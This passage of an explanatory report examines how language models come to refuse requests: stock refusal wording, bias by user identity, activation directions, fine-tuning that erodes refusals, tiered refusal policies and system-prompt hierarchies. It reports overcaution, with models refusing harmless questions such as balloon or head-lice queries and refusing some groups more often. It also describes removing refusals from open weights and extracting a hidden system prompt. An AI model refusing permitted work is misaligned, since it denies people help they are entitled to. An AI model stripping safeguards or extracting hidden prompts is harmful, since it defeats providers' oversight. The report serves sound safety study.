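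The formula also helps to explain why example refusals come before the rewards. If the starting model refused only once in 10,000 attempts, an advantage of 3β would raise that to about once in 500. In practice it might not even do that, because reinforcement learning scores only the responses the model writes, and the model would almost never write a refusal. Supervised fine-tuning raises the starting probability enough that the model writes refusals that can be rewarded.

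### Why harmless requests get refused

A parent who asks the pharmacy's assistant what kills head lice uses the word "kills", which also appears in requests for help with murder. Test sets such as XSTest and OKTest contain questions like this, which sound dangerous but aren't. Kim and Kim used these sets to look for a cause of false refusals in the training examples.

A typical example refusal begins with a stock statement, such as an apology and "I can't help with that", followed by a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim made several versions of the same 256 refusals, changing the wording as little as they could, and tuned a separate copy of each base model on each version. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B then complied with harmless questions (higher is better) and with harmful questions from the AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct sets (lower is better).

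| Refusals in the training examples | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock statement, then rationale | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock statement only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Rationale, then stock statement | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| One of 15 varied statements, then rationale | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |
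| Rationale only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Rationale only, naming the harmful act | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

Removing the stock statement raised compliance with the harmless XSTest questions from 39% to 71%. Compliance with harmful requests remained low, staying at 2% on one set and rising from 2% to 6% on the other. A model trained only on rationales still declines harmful requests, but does so by explaining the problem. When Kim and Kim asked one how to blow up a house, it responded that this was illegal and dangerous and gave no instructions. It did give instructions for blowing up a balloon, whereas the model trained with stock statements refused.

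The likely reason is that the stock statement makes the model's training task too easy. If every response to a harmful request opens with nearly the same words, the model can predict those words once it identifies a request as harmful. In a set of 256 requests, single words such as "kill" or "steal" may identify harmful requests almost as well as the meaning of the whole sentence does. A rationale has to begin differently for different requests. The rationale for a request about forging banknotes begins with the fact that counterfeiting money is illegal, and the model has to use more of the request's content to predict that.

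Several other results fit this explanation. The words "Thank you for asking!" do not express refusal, but putting them before every rationale lowered compliance on XSTest to 44%, presumably because they marked the harmful group just as an apology would. Varying the stock statement made the pattern harder to rely on, and compliance rose. The researchers also examined which words in 79 harmless XSTest questions most influenced how the model began its response. After training on rationales alone, the most influential words were relevant to the meaning in 78 of the questions. After training with the stock statement, they were relevant in only 7, and in 48 they merely sounded risky.

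Kim and Kim then tried to create false refusals. They chose five words (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot) and added the stock statement only to the refusals of requests that contained one of them, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless questions about shooting, such as how to shoot a good photograph, fell from 88% to 72%. It fell from 80% to 70% for "drug" and from 64% to 52% for "steal". The results for "kill" and "money" are weaker. Compliance for "kill" fell only from 82% to 76%, or three questions out of 50. For "money" it fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the researchers used any of the other four words, so most of that drop had little to do with the word "money".

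These were small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters in the main tests, and the researchers tuned them on examples without reinforcement learning. A leading commercial model goes through both kinds of training, and a reward like the one for safe-completions directly discourages bare refusals. So the study shows one way false refusals can arise, but not how many false refusals in current products arise that way.

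Refusals are still common in some subjects. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology prompts, gave Claude Opus 4.7 each of 12 harmless prompts five times, and the model refused 55 of the 60 attempts. Mistral Large 3 refused about 0.6% of 180 attempts, which also included more sensitive prompts. Amazon's Nova Pro refused almost none of the prompts in most framings but 86.7% in another. Companies clearly differ widely in what they restrict, although figures like these can include requests that a filter blocked as well as refusals that the model wrote. Opus 4.7 is no longer Anthropic's current model.

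### Who is asking, and about whom

If surface features of a request can trigger a refusal, facts about the user might too. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, tested this with more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. Each conversation opened with an invented user's self-introduction, followed by a request that the model sometimes refused. The model was more willing to argue for a position when the user seemed likely to hold it already. It refused requests for right-leaning arguments or policies 44% of the time for conservative users and 76% for liberal ones. For left-leaning requests, the rates were 68% for conservative users and 40% for liberal ones.

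The effect extended to facts about the user that have little to do with politics. The model treated fans of American football teams with conservative supporters more like conservatives, and it refused Los Angeles Chargers fans more often than fans of most other teams. It was also more likely to refuse women, younger users and Asian-American users when they asked for restricted information. However, ChatGPT wrote the introductions itself, only five for each group, and some were close to caricature. The study also observed only the responses, so a separate filter could have caused some of the refusals.

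GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and newer tests measure somewhat different things. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compares users who state their identity with users whose dialect only hints at it. Models often responded with needless requests for clarification, disproportionately when the user had stated an identity. For a customer who wants an answer, this has much the same effect as a refusal.

Other tests vary the group that a request is about. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model refused most often when the group was Jews or Muslims, and least often when it was Taoists. Among nationalities, refusal rates were near the highest for requests about Mexicans and near the lowest for requests about Americans, Canadians and French people. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama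 3 8B refused to respond to a statement that Judaism was the writer's heritage and identity, saying that a response might seem discriminatory. This looks like the same fault as the refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. Names of religious and ethnic groups appear often in hateful requests, so a model can learn to associate the names themselves with refusal. The audit found larger differences between groups in small and regional models than in leading ones, so a developer who chooses a small model to save money has more reason to test for this.

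### How a network represents refusal

While a model processes text, each layer produces several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can record the activations for requests the model refuses and for requests it answers, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in activation space along which refused requests tend to differ from answered ones.

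In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction of this kind controlled refusal in the chat models they studied. Strengthening it made a model refuse harmless requests, and weakening it made the model refuse less. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) examined 11 kinds of refusal and similar responses and found that this account was incomplete. Some kinds concerned safety, such as refusals to help with crime or hate speech. Others arose because the model lacked an ability, the question was incomplete, or a harmless question sounded dangerous.

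The 11 kinds had different directions. The researchers compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, so the directions were related but far from identical. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for responses about missing abilities or missing information.

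But strengthening any of the directions had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused. Gemma 2, a small open-weight model from Google, refused at least 92% of the requests it should have refused and at least 93% of the harmless ones, whichever direction the researchers used. The choice of direction mainly affected how the refusals were worded. One direction produced replies emphasizing that the model was not human, another produced short, confused replies, and the safety directions produced warnings about harm and the law.

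To find out why, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break activations down into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a small set of features that all 11 kinds of refusal shared, and many more that belonged to one or a few kinds. The shared features would explain why the directions have the same effect on whether a model refuses, and the others would explain the differences in style. Earlier research found that base models already refuse some requests, so tuning may largely strengthen features that pretraining created.

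In the three models Joad and colleagues tested, justified and false refusals rely on many of the same internal mechanisms, so a general adjustment affects both. This helps to explain why a provider can't remove false refusals simply by making a model refuse less often. The provider needs training that makes the model better at distinguishing requests it should refuse from those it should answer, as the rationales did in Kim and Kim's experiment. The models Joad and colleagues tested each had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and they make no claim about much larger ones.

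Someone who has a model's weights can suppress this kind of representation and so remove many of the model's refusals, but a developer with only API access cannot access the representation.

### One set of weights, several policies

OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra show that it's hard to reduce harmful answers without adding some false refusals. In biology tests without outside filters, the share of safe responses to the most severe requests rose from 94.3% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 99.8%. For dual-use requests, it rose from 91.1% to 97.0%. False refusals of harmless requests doubled, but only from 1.1% to 2.2%. Because OpenAI has over a billion users, that increase could still affect many people with ordinary biology questions.

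A provider could reduce this drawback by refusing more only when it has a reason to distrust the user. OpenAI trained Astra with a stricter refusal boundary, which the company can apply to users it has flagged as potentially high risk (*Safety overview*, 2026). In cybersecurity, this boundary rules out most of the dual-use help that the standard one allows. For example, a request to show that a software flaw is exploitable might be answered on one account and refused on another. OpenAI can also switch on a stricter boundary for biology in high-risk situations, and Astra scored 97.7% for safe completion under that boundary.

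OpenAI also built age-based rules into Astra's main tuning. When OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18, the model applies tighter rules on subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders and age-restricted goods.

In the earlier notation, the model's answer now also depends on a policy setting c:

y ~ p_θ(y | s, x, c)

The weights θ are the same for everyone, while c might stand for the standard boundary, the stricter one or the rules for teenagers. In terms of the reward formula, each setting has its own reward r_c, and the model learns a separate set of probabilities for each:

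π_c(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r_c(x, y)/β)

Suppose a model initially refuses a dual-use question 5% of the time. If refusing has an advantage of 3β under the strict setting and a disadvantage of 3β under the standard one, then after tuning the model would refuse about 51% of the time for a flagged user and 0.3% of the time for everyone else.

This makes safety tuning a little more flexible, because OpenAI can move an account from one boundary to another without changing Astra's weights, although creating a new boundary would still require more training. How well this works depends on how accurately OpenAI assigns people to a setting. If it wrongly flags a security researcher, Astra will refuse legitimate requests because it is correctly applying the wrong policy, and better refusal training would not prevent this.

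The stricter boundary is also an incomplete defence. In tests with cybersecurity prompts designed to get past refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI also expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with more legitimate work at launch than it ultimately intends.

Because the boundary is adjustable, developers can no longer guarantee the same refusal policy by pinning a product to a dated snapshot. Two companies can send the same request to the same version of Astra and get systematically different responses because OpenAI has assessed their accounts differently. If one company reports a refusal, the other may be unable to reproduce it even after repeated attempts.

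## What further training does to refusals

Models are often trained further after safety tuning. A provider may retune the model for one group of customers, a developer may train it on examples from a product, and anyone who downloads open weights can do either. This training, usually called fine-tuning, can change how often the model refuses, even when nobody intended it to.

### Why unrelated training moves refusals

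Suppose the pharmacy chain collects 1,000 good replies from its own staff and fine-tunes a model on them, so that the assistant will write in the same style. If xᵢ is a customer's question and yᵢ the pharmacist's reply, training adjusts the weights θ to minimise

L(θ) = −Σᵢ ln p_θ(yᵢ | s, xᵢ)

This is the pretraining penalty applied to whole replies. The questions are all ordinary and none of the replies is a refusal, so L doesn't measure how the model responds when someone asks how to poison a neighbour. The model can refuse that request less often without increasing the penalty. Its refusals may well change, because the same weights produce all of its responses. An adjustment that makes a direct answer more likely when a customer asks about cough syrup can do the same when someone asks about poison. Ordinary fine-tuning also lacks the KL penalty that limits such changes in reinforcement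 learning.

The same shift in the odds of a refusal can matter a great deal for some requests and very little for others. If fine-tuning divided those odds by 20 for every request, a refusal rate of 99.9% would fall only to 98%, while a rate of 90% would fall to 31%.

### How often harmless training weakens refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) documented how a model can lose its refusals by accident. Soon after OpenAI began to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers trained that model on Alpaca, a public set of harmless instructions and answers. They then gave it 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 gave 31.8% of the responses the worst possible score for harmfulness. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might forget its safety tuning, or that training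 it to be helpful might work against training it to be harmless. The paper also showed that someone who wanted to remove the refusals could do so cheaply.

The model and the service are now old, but newer models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They made most versions with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, and retrained all the weights for 18. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points, which was their threshold for counting refusals as weakened.

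Whether refusals weakened depended mostly on the type of training data. Three of the five datasets contained general instructions and answers, and refusals weakened in 81 of the 90 versions trained on them. The other two contained school maths problems and medical exam questions, and refusals weakened in only 3 of the 48 versions trained on them, all copies of one model trained on the maths problems. Llama 3.1 8B originally answered 0.7% of the harmful requests. After LoRA training on general instructions it answered 34–59%, and after full retraining 54–84%.

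Chance also affected how many harmful requests the models answered. Cao and colleagues trained each model three times on each dataset, changing only the random seed, and the share answered typically differed by 5 percentage points between runs and once by 26. A developer who repeats the training therefore has to test the new model too.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, report an even faster loss. After full retraining on just 100 Alpaca examples, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 75% of harmful requests, up from 6%. But the training was heavy enough to cut the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 69% to 55%. With 5,000 examples, the score fell to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A developer would probably notice damage on that scale and discard the model. Cao and colleagues used gentler settings, so their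 results are a better guide to what a careful developer might miss.

Harmless training can also make a model refuse more often. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that LoRA training on harmless data raised a small Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. Findings on maths training conflict. Llama 3.1 8B's refusals stayed intact after training on maths problems in Cao and colleagues' tests, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in the same model after LoRA training on the same problems. The type of data is a useful warning sign, but the finished model still needs to be tested.

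### What the model loses

Cao and colleagues found that models with refusals weakened by fine-tuning still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction had less effect at the point where the answer starts. They trained a simple classifier to separate the two kinds of request using each original model's internal activations, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, it separated the two groups about as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that answered 92% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer begins, the separation shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

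The loss was also less even than the division by 20 in the example above. The classifier's scores for the original model hardly predicted which harmful requests the fine-tuned version would answer, so a developer can't assume that only borderline requests will get through.

These measurements show that the change before the answer is correlated with the loss of refusals, but do not prove that it is the cause. Guo and colleagues tried to show cause by copying activations from a safe model into its fine-tuned version. Copying the final stage's activations restored 97% of the original preference for refusing, but a model computes its next word directly from those activations, so copying them would reverse almost any change in behaviour. A simpler experiment is more convincing. When the researchers made a fine-tuned model start its response with a fixed apology, unsafe answers fell from 60% to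 2% for one version of Llama and from 86% to 35% for another. The apology contains no information about which requests are harmful, so the model must have kept at least some of what it needed to finish the refusal.

### Training a model to sound warm

Training for tone can change refusals too. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested whether warmth makes models less accurate. They fine-tuned five models on 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, after GPT-4o had rewritten the replies in a warmer style with the same content. They counted refusals mainly to exclude them from the accuracy figures, and they report the counts in an appendix.

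The table shows the number of refusals before and after warmth training. MedQA contains medical exam questions, which the researchers reworded as questions about a relative. TriviaQA tests general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and the last set covers conspiracy theories. Each model received 14,000 prompts from each of the first three sets and 2,675 from the last.

| Model | MedQA | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | Conspiracy theories |
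|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 633 → 50 | 18 → 80 | 184 → 66 | 67 → 12 |
| Llama-8B | 708 → 56 | 45 → 61 | 129 → 50 | 65 → 66 |
| GPT-4o | 40 → 35 | 3 → 4 | 130 → 80 | 3 → 5 |
| Mistral-Small | 60 → 91 | 14 → 147 | 94 → 261 | 9 → 60 |
| Qwen-32B | 32 → 64 | 7 → 93 | 266 → 124 | 1 → 23 |

Warmth training cut both Llama models' refusals of medical questions by more than 90%, made little difference to GPT-4o's, and increased Mistral-Small's and Qwen-32B's. Mistral-Small refused more often on all four sets. Qwen-32B's total hardly changed, from 306 to 304, but it refused less often on one subject and more often on others.

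Ibrahim and colleagues also trained Llama-70B and Qwen-32B on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Llama-70B's medical refusals rose from 633 to 710 after this training, so their fall to 50 after warm training seems to come from warmth in particular. But fine-tuning on these conversations apparently also had an effect that didn't depend on tone. Llama-70B's refusals on conspiracy theories fell from 67 to 12 with warm training and to 6 with cold training, and both models refused less often on TruthfulQA after either kind.

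The counts are rough because they come from searches for phrases such as "I can't" and "as an AI". A warm reply that opens with "I can't imagine how hard this is" would count as a refusal, which may explain some of the increases. A refusal phrased as a gentle suggestion to see a doctor might be missed. Such errors are unlikely to explain a fall from 633 to 50, but the smaller changes are less reliable.

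However, the warm and original models refused the plainly harmful requests in AdvBench at similar rates. One possible reason is that the researchers sampled the training conversations equally from six categories, including refusals, so the training data contained many examples of a model declining politely.

Training that reduces refusals can also make medical answers less accurate. The version of *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* published in *Nature* (2026) reports that warmth training raised the average error rate on the medical questions by 8.6 percentage points. A pharmacy that fine-tuned a Llama model to sound friendlier might see it answer more customers and not notice that more of the answers were wrong.

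### Keeping refusals in place

*DataShield* (2026) divides the remedies into those that protect the weights and those that change the training data. The simplest change to the data is to add harmful requests paired with refusals, so that the penalty L includes a term for the behaviour the developer wants to keep. When Qi and colleagues added 250 such examples to Alpaca, the share of responses with the worst harmfulness score fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples, the share was no lower, at 22.1%.

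Repairing the model after fine-tuning has worked better in small models. Guo and colleagues brought unsafe answers back to 0% with 10 safety examples after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and with 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. The repair usually left general ability intact, although one model lost almost 11 points on a reading test. Guo and colleagues did not report whether the repaired models also refused harmless questions that sound dangerous, a possibility that Kim and Kim's results with stock refusals give reason to check.

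Filtering the training data is less dependable. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples least likely to interfere with safety. Compared with randomly chosen examples, these reduced unsafe answers from 83% to 54% in the best case and increased them from 63% to 71% in the worst.

LoRA protects the weights to some extent because it limits how far training can change them. It leaves a matrix of weights W fixed and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

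W′ = W + BA

If a weight matrix W has 4,096 rows and columns and LoRA's two thin matrices have a width of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers 2% of the time with LoRA and 75% of the time with full retraining. With 5,000 examples, the LoRA figure rose to 45%, so the protection weakens as the training data grow.

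Newer methods restrict the update further, to keep it away from the parts of the network that matter most for refusing. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that one such method, SaLoRA, raised the small Llama model's refusal rate to 99%, compared with 95% for ordinary LoRA. SaLoRA gave much less protection when 5% of the training examples were openly harmful. *RefusalGuard* proposes another such method, which preserved refusals better than LoRA during training on maths problems. Developers can use these methods only if they control the training process, which in practice usually means having open weights.

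### Retuning a model to refuse less

A provider can also reduce refusals on purpose. In August 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted security specialists. People who defend computer systems often need to show that a flaw is exploitable. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many of them had faced high refusal rates across leading models.

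OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how often models complete advanced security requests, such as developing an exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% under its normal safeguards and 2.0% with OpenAI's external safeguards removed for approved customers. The new GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, and its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%.

Removing Sol's external safeguards made almost no difference, so nearly all of the refusals on this test came from the model itself, and OpenAI had to change the weights to get it to answer. Raising the answer rate from 2.0% to 95.0% multiplies the odds of an answer by about 930. In the reward formula for safety tuning, the advantage of answering over refusing would have to rise by about 6.8β, if it changed by the same amount for every request.

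OpenAI designed the test to measure this reduction in refusals, so Sol's very low score doesn't reflect how it handles security work in general. The company recommends Sol without the external safeguards as the starting point for most defenders. The test also measures only whether a model responds, not how good the response is. Even deliberate retuning can have unplanned effects. On other tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits but worse at finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI attributes the weaker results to reports that were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

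GPT-6 Astra's two refusal boundaries share one set of weights, but GPT-5.6-Cyber is a separate model, so a wrong account setting can't give an ordinary customer its looser policy. However, OpenAI has to train, test and eventually replace a second model.

### Fine-tuning through a provider's service

A developer who fine-tunes a model through a provider's service uploads examples, and the provider runs the training and keeps the weights. The provider can therefore screen the examples before training and test the model afterwards. Microsoft has described both steps for its Azure service, where the job fails if the training data contains harmful content above a set level.

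According to OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each finished model in 13 categories, including illicit advice, hate, violence and instructions for self-harm. If too many responses in a category fail, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the developer which category caused the problem. All 13 categories concern harmful content. A model that had started to refuse harmless questions could pass every one, so developers have to test for false refusals themselves.

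The checks can also stop harmless projects. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complains that OpenAI rejected a training file as unsafe even though the company's own moderation model had flagged none of its entries. Another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, describes a model trained to plan data analysis that failed the safety tests, even though the same dataset and settings had previously produced a model that passed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. These two complaints don't show how common the problem is.

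OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers can't start training jobs after January 6, 2027. On January 14, it will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, two of the three models that the guide lists for fine-tuning, along with their fine-tuned versions. After OpenAI's announcement, the software company Tessl wrote that businesses could still fine-tune Gemini through Google's Vertex AI and Claude through Amazon Bedrock. The models on such services change, so a developer should check with the provider before planning a product around one.

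### Open weights

Once people have downloaded a model, its provider cannot enforce limits on how they retrain it. Qi and colleagues suggested that a licence could require safety checks before anyone releases a fine-tuned version, but acknowledged that such terms can be difficult to monitor and enforce. People already publish versions of open-weight models with the refusals removed, and others can download these without doing any training themselves.

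Supporters of open release can point out that some of those users have good reasons. A security tester or biologist who keeps getting false refusals can use such a version without applying to a provider or depending on how it classifies their account. Open weights also make research on refusals possible. Cao and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and Kim and Kim all needed access to weights, and customers could not have repeated most of their experiments through an API.

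Closed models may also never have been as secure as they seemed. In a policy brief, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argued that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. This argument was strong when anyone could fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo for a small fee, but it is weaker now that OpenAI tests fine-tuned models and is closing its fine-tuning service.

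The main argument against open release is that it can't be undone, whereas a provider that finds a fault in its fine-tuning service can block the affected models or shut the service down. Responsibility also becomes less clear. Qi and colleagues were unsure whether current law would hold anyone liable if one party built in safeguards and another removed them, perhaps by accident, before deploying the model.

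The risk of removing a model's refusals depends on what the model can do without them. If a small model knows little about weapons or hacking, removing its refusals mostly makes it less annoying to use. Removing them from Kimi K3.1 Pro is riskier, because it kept most of its hacking ability despite Moonshot's cuts to its training data. A provider deciding whether to publish a model's weights should therefore judge the risk as if the refusals were already gone.

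## Restriction by system prompts

A developer can lift a restriction in a system prompt without retraining the model. If a pharmacy deletes the line that confines its assistant to questions about opening hours and prescriptions, customers who ask about flu strains will probably get an answer. That isn't certain, because a model doesn't execute a system prompt the way a computer executes code.

### One sequence of tokens

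Before the model processes a request, the service joins the messages into a single sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark each message's role and where it begins and ends. The 2024 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* shows a message as a start marker, the role, an optional recipient (such as a Python program), the content and an end marker. For the flu question, the sequence might contain a message from OpenAI, the pharmacy's instructions, the customer's question and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then continues the sequence, much as a base model continues a document.

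OpenAI now reserves the "system" role for its own messages, although it used to call developers' messages "system" messages too.

The application sets the role of each message, and the model can't change it. A customer who types "I am the pharmacy's manager" has still sent a user message. Web pages and other tool results have their own role, which OpenAI gives no authority by default. If a retrieved leaflet contains an instruction, the model should treat it as part of the leaflet's contents, not as an order.

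In the earlier notation, the system prompt s now has two parts, s_p from the provider and s_d from the developer, and either may be empty:

y ~ p_θ(y | s_p, s_d, x)

The prompt affects the answer only by shifting these probabilities, and the weights θ determine how far it shifts them.

### Who may override whom

A provider can teach a model the instruction hierarchy by writing conversations in which two instructions conflict, having the model respond, and rewarding the responses that follow the higher-ranked instruction.

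OpenAI publishes its hierarchy of authority in the *Model Spec*. The latest version, introduced on October 29, 2026 in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is newly organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI still sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

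In the version of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gave every rule one of five levels of authority. The table gives an example of each.

| Level | Example of a rule | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Don't reproduce the lyrics of a song still under copyright | Nobody, through any message |
| System | Don't write erotica or extreme gore, except in contexts such as science, news or art | OpenAI, through a system message |
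| Developer | Give medical, legal and financial information, but not definitive advice | The developer, explicitly |
| User | Don't be gratuitously abusive | The developer or the user, explicitly |
| Guideline | Don't swear | The developer or the user, even by implication |

In the 2026 version of the Spec, OpenAI moved a rule about controlling the side effects of a model's actions from root to user level. OpenAI instructs each model to follow the version of the Spec it was trained on and to ignore earlier and later ones. A product pinned to an older model snapshot should therefore keep the older rules.

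To apply the ranking, a model should first gather every instruction that might be relevant to the request and assign each one the level of the message or rule it came from. It should then set aside any instruction that conflicts with the wording or intent of a higher-level one, or that a later message at the same level has replaced. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

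In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer's message permits a library assistant to output any book in full. The model should still refuse to reproduce a children's story, because the copyright rule is at root level, but it can offer a summary. In another, a developer has told a maths tutor not to give away solutions, so the model should keep giving hints even if the student demands the full solution. Even a message in OpenAI's own system role that announces a "safety testing mode" can't suspend the root rules.

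Because intent counts as well as wording, a prompt can restrict more than its author meant it to. If a recipe app's prompt mentions only recipes and culinary advice, OpenAI wants the model to decline a question about sports news because it is off-topic. The pharmacy could therefore cause the model to refuse the flu question by describing the assistant's job too narrowly, even if the prompt contains no prohibition.

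The difference between a hard rule and a default comes down to how much the answer depends on s. For a hard rule, the provider trains the model so that, for any forbidden answer y,

p_θ(y | s, x) ≈ 0 whatever s contains.

If a restriction is a default, the probability that the model produces the restricted output is low when the system prompt is empty but can be high when it contains the right instruction. Training covers only a sample of the prompts that people might write, so even a hard rule may fail with an unfamiliar prompt.

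Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, similarly ranks Anthropic first, then operators (its word for developers) and then users. Operators can restrict or loosen Claude's defaults within Anthropic's policies. They can also let users change some defaults, but can't give users more permission than operators have. Claude should follow an unusual instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, but should need more context the more harm the instruction could do.

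Users have a few protections that operators can't remove. For instance, Claude should always tell people what it can't help with, even if it doesn't explain why, so they can look elsewhere. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Developers can probably predict more easily from OpenAI's published rules than from Anthropic's text whether a model will accept a given instruction.

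### Who writes the prompt

The provider writes the system prompt for its own app. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps start every conversation with one, and that updates to it do not apply to the API. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) checked this by asking Claude Opus 4 through the API which model it was. It answered only that it was Claude, made by Anthropic, although the app's prompt contains the model's full name.

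Study mode, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in July 2025, consists of prompt instructions that the company wrote with teachers and other specialists. Willison, in *46 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, quotes a copy that forbids the model to answer homework questions and directs it to guide the student towards the answer. Because the refusal comes from the prompt, a student who leaves study mode can presumably get the solution from the same model. OpenAI also uses prompts to adjust tone. In January 2026 it updated ChatGPT's system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

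OpenAI promises in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. If local law requires a model to omit information that the Spec itself would allow, each response should state what kind of information is missing and why.

OpenAI encourages developers on its API to follow the same principles as ChatGPT but doesn't require them to. It gives developers broad latitude and expects those who restrict their users too much to lose them to competitors. Competition may protect the users of a recipe app, but it gives less protection to an employee who has to use the assistant their company bought.

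The provider may also add its own prompt to API requests. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through the API without a system prompt. The model answered correctly, although its weights can't contain that date. When Willison added a prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the same date in French, so the new prompt had not replaced the hidden text that contained the date.

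Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted what seemed to be the hidden prompt. It included the date, a statement that the model was an assistant accessed via an API, and a default level of detail of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison couldn't confirm the text, but thought it was probably accurate. When he asked GPT-5 about the setting, it gave a value of about 3.

The extracted text does not forbid any subject, but it could still affect what a customer learns. A model set to write briefly may leave out a detail, and the customer may then assume the model is withholding it. A developer can change the length setting, since the text instructs the model to defer to any developer or user requirements about length.

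Willison asked OpenAI to document the hidden prompt, but OpenAI has apparently not published the text. In the *Model Spec* of October 2025, OpenAI states that it may insert system messages and that developers may not know these messages exist or what they contain. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, lists the Spec as OpenAI's main published document on system instructions. A developer can therefore look up how OpenAI's messages rank against the pharmacy's, but not what they contain.

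### Changes to Claude's published prompts

Anthropic publishes successive versions of the core prompt for its apps, so outsiders can compare them. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found a long new passage in the September 2026 prompt for Claude Fable 5.1. It instructs Claude not to reproduce song lyrics, poems or passages from books and articles, even in part. Works first published before 1929 are exempt, but Claude must rely on its own knowledge of the date and decline when unsure. Claude could therefore wrongly refuse a teacher who asks for an obscure poem from 1910. The prompt also instructs Claude, once it has declined, to keep declining reworded versions of the request for the rest of the conversation, so a mistaken refusal is likely to persist.

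The new passage also forbids drawing known characters. In its example, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. When Willison sent Claude the same request, Claude declined to draw Sonic and offered a skateboarding axolotl instead, almost exactly as in the example.

Willison suspects that Anthropic added the lyrics rule because two music publishers had just sued it for training on lyrics. The timing fits, but in May 2025 Willison had already found a ban on quoting lyrics in any form in the leaked search instructions for Claude 4, which Anthropic had not published. Anthropic may therefore have extended an old rule to chats without web search, or just moved it into the part of the prompt that it publishes. Comparing published versions can't show which happened, because Anthropic still doesn't publish the versions used in chats with search turned on. The published prompts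 also omit the descriptions of Claude's tools.

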